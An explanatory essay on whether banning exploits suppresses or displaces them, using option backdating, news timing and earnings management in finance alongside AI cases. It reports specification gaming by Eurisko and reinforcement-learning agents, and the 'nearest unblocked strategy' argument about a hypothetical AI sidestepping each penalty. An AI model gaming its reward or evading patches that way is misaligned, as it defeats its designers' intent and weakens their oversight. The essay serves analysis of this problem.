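# Banning exploits one at a time: what financial misconduct and trained AI show about suppression and displacement

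## The question, and how displacement can be told from suppression

A rule against one way of cheating can end the cheating, reduce it, or shift it to a method the rule does not mention. Criminologists call this last outcome displacement. Financial regulators see it when traders replace a banned trade with a similar one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) see it when they train a system by rewarding high scores and the system earns its score in a way nobody intended. Regulators and developers both have to choose between banning known tricks one at a time and changing something more basic. The better choice depends on how much of the banned behaviour shifts to other methods.

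An early case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University. It altered existing ideas, tested the results and kept what worked. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends an imaginary budget of a trillion credits on up to 100 ships. Each ship has about 50 features to choose, which makes too many combinations to try them all. The game's designers had run a computer model and concluded that about 20 enormous ships made the best fleet, and most entrants brought similar fleets.

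Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper on the program, describes a typical battle. The first exchange of fire sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships and 5 of the enemy's, leaving 81 against 15. After four exchanges, 46 remained against 1. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship, so agile that ordinary weapons could not hit it. Because the rules allowed repairs during a battle, a losing side could leave that ship alone at the front, repair everything else and begin again. Eurisko won the tournament, and most opponents resigned within a round or two.

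The organisers then changed the rules to ban repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless. They also banned a kind of fighter that carried its own launching gear and discarded it after launch, and they slowed a manoeuvre in which damaged warships swapped places with fresh ones from the rear, as Lenat recounted in a companion paper. Housman (1982), in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted 15 proposals, several of them to rule out specific tricks. One dealt with players who bought a single weapon of each of many types just to absorb damage. Most of Eurisko's ships had carried a single laser for that purpose.

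Lenat entered and won again in 1982. Most of his new fleet was very fast and had no armour. Lenat judged that the new rules had created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship firing on itself and sinking so that its slowness would not reduce the whole fleet's agility. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, the organisers told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

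The story is limited evidence of displacement. Nearly all of it comes from Lenat, who went through the program's results every morning, threw out poor ideas and credited himself with 60 percent of the first win. The rules changed in many places at once, so nobody can match each new design to a particular ban. The second fleet was also nearly the reverse of the first. Only a general rule of thumb carried over, that the best design is usually almost but not quite extreme, and no ban on a particular design affected that rule.

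### Optimizers, exploits and patches

Eurisko was an optimizer, which is something that searches for whatever scores best on a given measure. A firm is also an optimizer, and so is a trader whose bonus depends on quarterly profit. The measure may be battles won, profit or points in a video game. An exploit is a way of scoring well on the measure, or of staying within the letter of a rule, while defeating its purpose. In Traveller, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100 or from 82 to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit removed one person and left enough crew to run the ship. A patch is a rule, penalty or fix aimed at one known exploit.

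AI developers run into exploits mostly through reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. A household robot might gain reward for putting a mug in the sink and lose some for breaking it. If its designers reward it for reducing visible clutter, it may learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards. Researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking when a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Where no formula captures what people want, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences and use its score as the reward. The reward model can have loopholes too.

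*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts by AI researchers of surprising behaviour, and a few describe what happened after the first exploit was patched. In one, agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world without edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever, so the researchers enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it. Later the agents learned to exploit flaws in the simulated physics. The seekers rode on top of boxes to get over the hiders' forts, and the hiders pushed ramps out through the walls of the play area.

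Another account shows how hard it can be to tell whether a patch caused the next exploit. Researchers rewarded agents in the video game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grow back. The agents repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. Agents in the same project also learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, after which the game's built-in player took over and fought well in their place. Dharna and colleagues present this second exploit as what followed the patch for the first. But Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account, places it in the first experiments without the extra reward for damage, so the agents may have found it without a patch prompting them.

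Sometimes one fix is enough. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stood in the first town watching the animated water and flowers, which kept changing. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. The higher threshold applied to every small animation in the game, so it was much broader than a ban on watching flowers.

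These broader fixes come in two kinds. A mechanism fix removes what made a whole family of exploits possible. Lenat had to make one in Eurisko, a program that scored the worth of its own rules of thumb. One rule reached nearly the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new idea appeared. Because the rules could alter the program's code, including any safeguard added to it, Lenat set apart a small core that the rest of the program could not modify. An incentive change leaves the exploits possible but makes exploits in general less attractive by changing what the optimizer is paid for, rewarded for or taught. Moving a trader from a profit bonus to a fixed salary would be an example.

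### Why a ban might only move the problem

In AI safety, the argument for expecting displacement is called the nearest unblocked strategy. The phrase means the option most like the banned one that the ban does not cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out the argument in detail. (AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) The argument needs three premises.

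The first premise is that the goal stays the same. A ban removes one option but not whatever made it attractive, so a search that ranked that option first will now return the second-ranked one. The second premise is that the ban is narrower than the harm. People who write rules describe the cases they have seen, and the boundary of what they object to may be very intricate. For example, the set of molecules that are poisonous has no simple chemical description. Theorems on imperfect rewards suggest that such gaps are hard to avoid. The last premise is that a close substitute exists and the optimizer can find it.

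Arbital illustrates the argument with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. As it grows more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It turns to cocaine. They penalise all known drugs, and it starts looking for a new one. They penalise any forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay humans to do it, and then to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. In symbols, the AI has preferences U<sub>i</sub> in round i and settles on the best option it can reach, X<sub>i</sub>. The programmers dislike X<sub>i</sub> and add a penalty P<sub>i</sub>, so that U<sub>i+1</sub> = U<sub>i</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>. This seems to work until the AI's range of options widens. Its new favourite, X<sub>i+1</sub>, then differs from X<sub>i</sub> by the smallest change that escapes the penalty. In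 practice, a patched system can therefore look fixed until it becomes more capable.

The argument fails in any case where one of its premises is false. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), a ban on the centre square works completely, since anyone can inspect the other eight squares and confirm that none is a near-copy of the centre. A ban may also change the goal. For example, a trader who sees a colleague go to prison may lose interest in the whole line of business. Stuart Armstrong has replied that patches can be generalised, which would undercut the second premise. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented on the article, objected that anyone was unlikely to build a system to maximise something subject to a list of exceptions, because the design looks doomed for many other reasons. On his view, the argument counts against one way of building AI and has little bearing on others.

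The article asserts that, among people, outlawing a profitable strategy "very often" produces a similar one that barely evades the letter of the law. It gives no cases or counts, but the claim can be tested against financial records.

### A worked example

Suppose honest work pays 5, and three exploits, A, B and C, pay 10, 8 and 6. An optimizer that maximizes only pay chooses A, which pays 5 more than honest work. The authorities discover and ban A, then B, then C.

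| Banned so far | Best exploit left | Honest work | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, paying 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A | B, paying 8 | 5 | 3 |
| A and B | C, paying 6 | 5 | 1 |
| A, B and C | None | 5 | 0 |

A single optimizer of this kind cheats until the last ban and then stops, but in a group, cheating can fall with each ban. Suppose five people face the same choices, and fear or conscience offsets the gain from cheating by 0 for one person and by 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the others. With nothing banned, the gain of 5 exceeds all of these amounts, so all five cheat. The ban on A reduces the gain to 3, and three people still cheat. After the ban on B only one does, and after the ban on C nobody does.

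After the first ban, two of the five people using exploit A stopped and three moved to B. Suppression is the fall in total misbehaviour after a ban, counting any substitutes, which here is two cases out of five. Displacement is the misbehaviour that moves to another method, place, time or person because of the ban, which here is three cases. An investigator who counted only exploit A would see five cases fall to zero and report a complete success. Displacement can also increase the total harm. If each use of B hurts outsiders twice as much as each use of A, three people using B do more damage than five people using A did.

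The bans in the table succeed because the list of exploits is short. Suppose instead that A were followed by many exploits that each yield 8. The first ban would cut the gain over honest work from 5 to 3, and later bans would leave it at 3 as long as another exploit remained. But the optimizer would still have to find the next exploit. If the effort of searching outweighed the gain of 3, honest work would be the better option and the bans would hold, however many exploits remained undiscovered. The number of exploits therefore matters less than how hard the next one is to find, and the search can get easier as an optimizer gains experience or computing power.

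Now suppose the authorities introduce a check that lowers the payoff of every exploit by 6, such as an audit that catches all kinds of cheating equally well. A now yields 4, B yields 2 and C yields nothing. Honest work still yields 5, so it beats all three, as well as any number of undiscovered exploits that would have yielded 8. But checks can also make honest work less rewarding. If this one lowers the payoff of honest work by 2, honest work yields 3 and A wins again with 4. To work alone, the check has to lower A's payoff by at least 5 more than it lowers the payoff of honest work, and by more than 5 if a tie is not good enough. A ban on A can make up the shortfall, even though the ban would fail by itself. With A banned and the same check in place, the best remaining exploit yields 2 and honest work yields 3.

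### Measuring displacement

Criminologists have worked on this problem for decades, because critics of crime prevention have long claimed that a burglar who meets a better lock goes next door. Criminologists distinguish several kinds of displacement: to another place (spatial), another time (temporal), another victim or object (target), another method (tactical) or another type of crime (offence). They also look for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces crime it did not target. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the example of a project against commercial burglary that may also reduce shoplifting.

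*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures that change the opportunity for a crime more than the criminal's motives. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the 574 observations from these evaluations, and diffusion of benefits appeared in 27 percent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's breakdown by type covers 572 of the observations.

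| Type of movement | Times examined | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

These figures are evidence against the belief that displacement is inevitable. Guerette and Bowers also found that where displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, a later review of policing concentrated on particular places, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) also judged diffusion more likely than displacement.

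The near-tie between 26 and 27 percent is a little too reassuring about banned methods, though, because it depends on the spatial observations, which make up almost half the total and are the only type in which diffusion was more common than displacement. Without them, displacement appears in 84 of 300 observations (28 percent) and diffusion in 52 (17 percent). The tactical type is the closest to a switch between exploits, and researchers examined it only 49 times. They saw displacement in 11 of those cases, which is a minority but nearly twice the number in which they saw diffusion.

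According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each evaluation held evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the studies, however, had designs too weak for a confident answer, and most did not allow a comparison of how much crime moved with how much the measure prevented. Researchers who found no displacement may also have looked in the wrong place.

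A fair test therefore counts the likely substitutes as well as the banned act. Ideally, investigators list those substitutes beforehand, because if they choose them afterward they can always find something that rose. The test also needs a comparison group that the ban did not touch. Suppose a banned practice falls from 100 cases a year to 20, while a similar practice that remains legal rises from 50 to 90. Half of the 80 lost cases appear to have moved. But if the first practice stayed at 100 among comparable firms outside the ban, and the second rose from 50 to 70, then the ban accounts for only 20 of the additional cases, a quarter of the 80, and total misconduct is 60 cases lower than it would have been. If the first practice had also declined among the outside firms, the ban would account for less of the original fall.

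The remaining requirement is time, and the amount needed depends on the optimizer. The organisers of the 1982 Traveller tournament announced their final rules only a week or so before play. Lenat told Johnson that in the first year, Eurisko could not have found a winning fleet that quickly. By the second year the program had general rules of thumb that still applied under the new rules, and a week was enough.

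## Executive stock options: from backdated grants to timed news

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy company shares later at a set price, called the exercise price. American companies have usually set it equal to the market price on the day they grant the option, so the option pays only if the shares rise afterwards. Suppose a chief executive (CEO) receives options on 100,000 shares and uses them when the shares reach $70. The profit is $2 million if the grant-day price was $50, and $2.1 million if it was $49. A 2 percent dip on the grant day is therefore worth $100,000 to the CEO, even if the shares recover the next morning.

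An executive can obtain a low exercise price by influencing either the grant date or the share price on that date. In backdating, the company picks a past day when the share price was low and records it as the grant date. In spring-loading, it makes the grant shortly before releasing good news. In bullet-dodging, it postpones the grant until bad news has pushed the price down. If the date is fixed, an executive can still release bad news before the grant and delay good news until after it.

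### How backdating worked and how it came to light

Bickley and Shorter (2008) give a hypothetical case in *Stock Options*, a report for the US Congress. A company's shares stand at $50 on 31 December 1998, when it grants its CEO options on 10,000 shares. The CEO secretly records the grant date as 15 August, when the price was at its low for the year, $30. That adds $200,000 to the paper value of the options. If the CEO exercises them two years later at a share price of $75, the profit is $450,000, instead of the $250,000 it would have been with an honest date.

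The company could have openly offered an exercise price of $30, but then it would have had to record the $20 discount as an expense. It might also have lost a tax deduction, because federal law limited the deduction for executive pay above $1 million unless the pay depended on performance. Backdating avoided both costs, and slow reporting made it easy to hide. Before August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. The SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of looking back over the period between quarterly board meetings for the lowest share price (Heron and Lie, 2006, *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*). The SEC said this led Peregrine to understate its expenses by about $90 million.

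The evidence that such cases were common came from share prices. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) examined 5,977 grants to CEOs from 1992 to 2002. It measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. For the 1,668 grants that followed no annual schedule, abnormal returns averaged minus 3 percent over the 30 trading days before the grant, with most of the fall in the last ten. They then averaged 2 percent over the ten days after the grant and almost another 2 percent over the next twenty. For the 1,426 grants that seemed to follow a schedule, the fall and the later rise were each only about 1 percent.

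CEOs with inside knowledge of their own companies could have produced this pattern without backdating, so Lie also looked at the part of the returns that market-wide movements explained. That part was also unusually low before the grants and unusually high after them. A CEO may know what the company will announce next week but is unlikely to know what the whole market will do, while anyone can look back and pick out last month's low. Lie concluded that companies had chosen at least some of the dates in hindsight, but allowed that some insiders might be able to forecast the market.

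The pattern also grew stronger over the period. The economist David Yermack had drawn attention to suspicious grant timing in an academic journal in 1997, but this evidently did not discourage the practice.

### Two-day reporting

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which led the SEC to shorten the reporting deadline. From 29 August 2002, executives had to report each option grant within two business days. The deadline took effect before Lie had published the backdating hypothesis, and it did not single out backdating. It removed most of the hindsight that backdating depends on, which makes it closer to a mechanism fix than to a patch.

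In their journal article, Heron and Lie compared unscheduled grants at large companies before and after the reporting deadline took effect. In the earlier period, which began in January 2000, the average abnormal return was about six times larger in the week before a grant and about five times larger in the week after it than in the later period. The pattern disappeared for grants reported within one day. It remained for grants reported after two days and was stronger for those that missed the deadline. Roughly a fifth of grants were reported late.

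Heron and Lie (2006), in *What fraction of stock option grants to top executives have been backdated*, then estimated how common the practice was, using 39,888 grants by 7,774 companies. For each grant, they subtracted the share's return over the 20 trading days before the grant date from its return over the 20 days after. Without manipulation, about half of these differences should be negative. Backdating turns some negative differences into positive ones, so the shortfall in negative differences can be used to estimate how many grants companies manipulated. For example, if 1,000 grants produce only 385 negative differences instead of the expected 500, then 115 are missing, and the estimate is 115 divided by 500, or 23 percent.

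They estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23.0 percent of unscheduled grants at the market price before the deadline changed, and 10.0 percent afterwards. After the change, the rate was 7.0 percent for grants reported on time and 19.9 percent for those reported late.

The late grants are a poor comparison group, even though the rule had not constrained them in practice. A company that backdates a grant by more than two business days automatically appears to have reported it late, so manipulation itself puts grants into the late group. The fall from 23.0 to 10.0 percent across all the grants is more useful, although it has no outside comparison group. Heron and Lie accept that closer scrutiny by investors after Enron may have contributed to the weaker pattern.

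One strength of the estimate as a test of displacement is that it counts any practice that makes shares do worse before a grant than after it, including spring-loading. If companies had replaced backdating with spring-loading among these unscheduled grants, the figure would have stayed near 23 percent. For grants reported within one day, which companies could hardly have backdated but could still have spring-loaded, the estimate was only 0.3 percent. The evidence up to the end of 2005 therefore points to suppression.

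Schipani, Seyhun and Avci (2016) are more pessimistic in *Ending Executive Manipulations of Incentive Compensation*. They found that backdating continued because some executives ignored the deadline, and that the reforms had failed to stop spring-loading and bullet-dodging. Manipulation could still have fallen a lot, since a practice can continue at less than half its former rate. These findings are evidence that old methods survived, but not that a ban pushed executives towards new ones.

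### Fixed dates and timed news

Backdating became a public scandal in March 2006, when the *Wall Street Journal* began identifying suspect companies. The SEC had as many as 160 investigations open at once. Bickley and Shorter report that by November 2007 the SEC had brought civil cases against seven companies and 26 former executives, and the Department of Justice had filed at least ten criminal cases. William McGuire, the former head of the health insurer UnitedHealth, surrendered about $200 million in options and later agreed to return about $419 million in options and other benefits.

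Other rules had changed by then. In December 2004 the body that sets American accounting standards required companies to deduct the cost of options from their earnings. Under the old rules, companies could report no cost for an option whose exercise price equaled the market price. In December 2006 the SEC required companies to disclose more about how they granted options.

Many companies also began making grants on fixed dates. A company that sets the date in advance cannot later pick a day when the share price was lower, or move the grant to suit the news. Bickley and Shorter listed compulsory scheduling among further measures that policymakers might consider. But with a fixed date, the CEO knows, perhaps months ahead, exactly when a low share price will be valuable.

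Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018), in *Right on Schedule*, looked for signs that CEOs had used this knowledge. They analyzed 1,500 companies that granted options, studying scheduled grants from 2007 to 2011. On average, share prices fell over the 90 days before a grant and began to recover immediately afterwards, forming a V-shaped pattern of about 2 percent. The companies had set the grant dates beforehand, so they could not have produced the V by waiting for a dip to make the grant.

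The pattern was stronger where the CEO stood to gain more, as with a larger grant, and where the CEO had more power to influence the share price. Chance would not produce either link. Daines and colleagues also identified several ways CEOs lowered the price. Companies released bad news before the grant and held good news until after it, and they shifted reported earnings from before the grant to after it. If the bad news had fairly described the company's prospects, the shares should not have bounced back as soon as the CEO had the options. The researchers tested a range of innocent explanations, and none fitted the data.

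On conservative assumptions, the estimated average gain was just over $100,000 per CEO, on top of salary and the official value of the options. That is small compared with the sums in the best-known backdating cases. But in Stanford Business' *How CEOs Reinvented The Dating Game Scandal In Stock Options* (2018), Daines argued that timing news might be worse than backdating. Backdating overpaid executives and falsified the accounts, but it did not require anyone to push the share price down. Timing news distorts the price for months and gives executives a reason to delay good projects.

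The harm to others could exceed the CEO's gain. In a company worth $5 billion, a 2 percent distortion misprices the shares by $100 million, about a thousand times what the average CEO gained. Most shareholders lose little because they do not trade during the dip. Those who sell receive too little, but the buyers gain what the sellers lose, so much of the effect is a transfer between investors, not a net loss. Delayed projects, however, would be a loss to everyone. The argument that CEOs delay projects rests on their incentive to do so, and the $100,000 estimate does not measure how often they do.

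### Did the reforms cause the switch?

This sequence fits the nearest unblocked strategy well. CEOs still wanted a low price on the grant date, and although fixed dates kept them from choosing the day, they still had considerable control over the news. Stanford Business says the newer scheme replaced the original. Heron and Lie had earlier found no abnormal pattern where executives reported grants within a day, which encouraged the belief that the abuse was over, but their data ended before the scandal and the widespread move to scheduled grants that followed. An investigator who checked only unscheduled grants would also have missed the newer practice.

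The main objection is that timed news seems to be older than the reforms. David Aboody and Ron Kasznik studied 2,039 apparently scheduled grants from 1992 to 1996, when backdating was still easy. According to Lie's summary, abnormal returns were close to zero before the grants and almost 2 percent in the 30 days after them. Aboody and Kasznik concluded that executives were timing the release of information around fixed grant dates. If they are right, some of what Daines and colleagues found might have happened without the reforms.

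This objection depends on what counts as a scheduled grant. Aboody and Kasznik included any grant made within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's, so a company still had about two weeks from which to pick, in hindsight, a day when the share price was low. Heron and Lie explain that Lie found a pattern around such grants too, but could no longer discern it when counting only grants made within one day of the anniversary. This could mean that much of the apparent news timing of the 1990s was backdating and that the V that appeared after 2007 was largely new, which would strengthen the case for displacement. But the narrower definition also leaves fewer grants to study, so a small effect could have gone undetected.

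The available figures allow only a rough comparison of the gains. The table combines results from Lie for 1992 to 2002, Aboody and Kasznik for 1992 to 1996, Heron and Lie for 2002 to 2004, and Daines and colleagues for 2007 to 2011.

| Type of grant | Period | Average abnormal price movement |
|---|---|---|
| Unscheduled | 1992–2002 | Down 3% in the 30 trading days before, up almost 4% in the 30 after |
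| Scheduled, within a week of the anniversary | 1992–2002 | Down about 1% in the 30 days before, up about 1% in the 30 after |
| Scheduled, within a week of the anniversary | 1992–1996 | No clear movement before, up almost 2% in the 30 days after |
| Unscheduled, under two-day reporting | 2002–2004 | Down about 1% in the month before, up about 2% in the month after |
| Scheduled | 2007–2011 | V-shaped pattern of about 2% |

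The price recovery after the grant date best indicates how much the recipient gained, because it approximates the gap between the recorded price and a fair one. For options on $5 million of shares, a recovery of almost 4 percent is worth nearly $200,000 and a recovery of 2 percent about $100,000, provided the shares are above the exercise price when the CEO exercises the options. The average gain on a grant therefore seems to have roughly halved between the unscheduled grants of the 1990s and the scheduled grants after 2007.

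The averages hide a difference in how the gains were spread. If about a quarter of the earlier grants produced the whole 4 percent, each of those grants gained about 16 percent. The comparison is also between unscheduled and scheduled grants. The later V is no smaller than the V for scheduled grants in the 1990s. A full account would need the total value of both kinds of grant before and after the reforms. A more direct test would follow companies as they adopted fixed dates and compare them with companies that had always used fixed dates. The sample used by Daines and colleagues begins after the reforms, so it can't be used for that test.

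Partial displacement is the most reasonable reading. Two-day reporting greatly reduced backdating without a matching rise in spring-loading. Fixed grant dates then prevented much of the remaining backdating, but they also let CEOs time news around more grants, as some may already have been doing. Executives probably gained less as a result, but it is unknown whether the harm to everyone else also fell.

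### The SEC's later rules

Spring-loading remained possible for any company that kept control of its grant dates. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Tightens Accounting for Spring Loaded Equity Awards*, the SEC's chief accountant told companies in 2006, during the backdating scandal, to value grants at the unadjusted share price even if they held inside information. A company about to announce good news could therefore ignore that news when it recorded the cost of its options. In July 2020 the photography company Kodak made large grants to executives the day before a major announcement. In November 2021 the SEC issued new guidance on how companies should account for spring-loaded awards and disclose their cost.

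A disclosure rule, Item 402(x), followed in December 2022. Proskauer's *Option Grant Practices* explains that companies must describe their policies on timing option grants around the release of important inside information, and list in a table any options granted to their top executives from four business days before such a release to one business day after it. The rule allows these grants but relies on the embarrassment of reporting them to discourage companies from making them.

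JD Supra's *The SEC Continues its Efforts to Improve Option Grant Practices* predicted that more companies would make grants at least two business days after each annual or quarterly filing, which would keep the grants out of the table. This is partly what the SEC wanted, because once investors have read the filing, the share price already reflects its good news and the simplest form of spring-loading fails. But according to the article, a company may still hold information that is not yet ready for release. A CEO can also benefit from this timing by putting bad news in the filing and saving good news for the next quarter. Daines and colleagues found a dip that developed over 90 days, and a window of a few days around each announcement would miss most of it.

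Companies with calendar financial years first had to comply in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents they send to shareholders before annual meetings. The law firm Troutman (2025) reviewed early examples and found that only Visa disclosed a formal policy on award timing, although all the companies reported consistent practices. Troutman judged that the rule was having its intended effect in this respect. Its evidence is what companies wrote about their grants, and no published study appears to have measured whether share prices around the grants changed.

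Sen proposed a method for part of that work. Researchers would measure abnormal returns from the day the SEC receives the report of a grant, because nobody can backdate the receipt. A rise after that day would point to spring-loading. To detect timed news as well, researchers would have to look for a dip in the months before the grant.

The rule may change before much data accumulates. On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to simplify executive pay disclosure and cut the number of executives it covers at most companies from five or more to two. The proposal would also remove a list of example topics for companies to discuss, which includes the timing of awards. If the table of closely timed grants were kept but used the new definition of covered executives, it would omit grants to most other senior executives. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure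 Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in force for now. If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, companies with calendar financial years could use them from 2028 and would have to from 2029.

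## Company earnings after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The U.S. Congress's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* became law on 30 July of that year, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. It led to two-day reporting of option grants, but it dealt mainly with company accounts. The Act made it riskier to inflate profits through bookkeeping, but did much less about managers who inflate profits by changing how they run the business. Researchers have therefore used it to test for displacement, with conflicting results.

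### Two ways to reach a profit target

Managers of listed companies often aim for a particular profit figure, perhaps to avoid a loss, match last year's profit or meet stock market analysts' forecasts. Steering reported profit towards such a target is called earnings management.

One method uses accruals, the accounting entries that make profit differ from cash received. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods on credit and expects that customers will never pay for 5 percent of them, so it records a $5 million expense. If its managers estimate 3 percent instead, profit is $2 million higher, although nothing about the business has changed. If 5 percent does go unpaid, the company must record the other $2 million later. *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) explains that accrual earnings management usually reverses in this way.

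Real earnings management changes what the company does. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, examined three forms: offering discounts to bring forward next year's sales, cutting spending on research or advertising, and making more goods than the company expects to sell. Overproduction raises reported profit by spreading fixed costs over more units. Suppose a factory costs $10 million a year to keep open and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000, each unit carries $100 of the fixed cost, and all $10 million counts against profit. If it makes 125,000, each carries $80. The units sold then account for only $8 million, and the other $2 million is recorded as part of the value of the unsold stock. Profit rises by $2 million, even though the company has spent cash on goods that nobody has ordered.

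These actions can do lasting damage. Customers learn to wait for discounts, unsold goods need storage, and cancelled research produces nothing. Managers still take them. In a survey of financial executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 80 percent said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if it meant a small loss of value.

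### What the Act made riskier

The Act required chief executives to vouch personally for their companies' accounts, and they could lose bonuses if those accounts broke the reporting rules. It also created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Larger companies had to have their internal financial controls audited. Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, argued that greater legal liability, more independent auditors and public suspicion of aggressive accounting made accrual management harder and riskier.

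An auditor can object to an unrealistic estimate of bad debts but cannot reverse a cut to the research budget. Ewert and Wagenhofer note that accounting standards often cannot distinguish normal transactions from those that managers make only to change the reported figures. Roychowdhury cited a review of SEC cases against companies accused of overstating profits, and the review listed no case that began with decisions about pricing, production or discretionary spending. Real earnings management was therefore a close substitute that the Act left largely unrestricted, and managers already knew how to use it.

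### Evidence of a switch

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) provide the best-known evidence that managers switched from accrual-based to real earnings management. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, they found that accrual-based management rose from 1987 until the Act and then fell, while real management fell before the Act and rose afterwards. Their 2007 draft, which covers 8,157 American non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005, describes the method in detail.

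Outsiders cannot observe earnings management directly, so the researchers estimated what each company's accounts would normally look like and measured the difference. For every industry and year, they fitted the equation

TA<sub>t</sub>/A<sub>t−1</sub> = k<sub>1</sub>(1/A<sub>t−1</sub>) + k<sub>2</sub>(ΔREV<sub>t</sub>/A<sub>t−1</sub>) + k<sub>3</sub>(PPE<sub>t</sub>/A<sub>t−1</sub>) + ε<sub>t</sub>

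Here TA is total accruals (profit minus operating cash flow), A is total assets, ΔREV is the change in revenue and PPE is the value of property, plant and equipment. When the researchers used the fitted equation to predict a company's normal accruals, they subtracted the change in unpaid customer bills from the change in revenue, because managers may have created some of those credit sales to raise profit. The gap between actual and predicted accruals is called discretionary accruals. The main analysis used the absolute size of this gap, because inflating accruals in one year tends to depress them later.

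To measure real earnings management, the researchers used similar equations to predict operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending from a company's sales. They put the three differences between actual and predicted values on a common scale and added them to form an index. The table gives the draft's estimates of how far each measure was from its long-run trend.

| Measure | 2000–2001, the scandal years | 2002–2005, after the Act |
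|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, absolute size | +2.7% of assets | −1.5% of assets |
| Production costs | +0.8% (could be chance) | +3.2% |
| Discretionary spending | +0.8% | −1.1% |
| Operating cash flow | −0.7% | +0.7% |
| Combined index of real management | +0.033 | +0.041 |

Higher production costs and lower discretionary spending are what one would expect if managers had turned to overproduction, discounts and budget cuts. The combined index is weaker evidence that the Act caused this shift, because most of its rise came before the Act. It was already 0.033 above trend in the two years before.

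The index is also flawed because it falls when companies cut discretionary spending, even though such cuts are a form of real earnings management. Discounts and overproduction can also lower it by reducing cash flow. This may explain why, in the draft, companies that had only just reached a profit target scored lower on the index than other companies both before and after the Act, although they were the most likely to have manipulated their earnings.

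Cohen and colleagues also compared these near-miss companies before and after the Act. Among those that barely matched the previous year's profit, discretionary accruals fell from an average of 4.8 percent of assets to 2.9 percent, while the index of real management rose from −0.103 to 0.004. The pattern fits a switch from accrual management to real management, but Cohen and colleagues did not attribute it to the Act alone and could not tell whether total earnings management had changed. The scandals had made investors and auditors more watchful, and executive pay was changing too. Stock options peaked at about 45 percent of top executives' pay in 2001. Accrual management had earlier grown alongside share-based pay, although executives inflated profits less when they were receiving new options, which fits their interest in a low share price at the grant.

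Other researchers have isolated the Act's effect on accruals more successfully. In *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, Crews and Wilson review two studies with useful comparison groups. Iliev found lower discretionary accruals in companies just above the $75 million market value at which the audit of internal controls became compulsory than in companies just below it. Lobo and Zhou found that discretionary accruals fell in Canadian companies that also listed their shares in the United States, and so came under the Act, when compared with Canadian companies that did not. The Act therefore probably reduced accrual management, but these comparisons do not show whether it increased real management.

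### Why a fixed target matters

A simple model shows when a switch should occur. Suppose a manager must raise reported profit by 10 to reach a target, adding a through accruals and r through real actions, so a + r = 10. The manager's total risk and effort is (c<sub>1</sub>a² + c<sub>2</sub>r²)/2. Because the amounts are squared, each further unit adds more to this total than the last, much as a large adjustment attracts more attention than a small one. The total is lowest when the last unit adds the same amount of risk and effort by either method, which means c<sub>1</sub>a = c<sub>2</sub>r.

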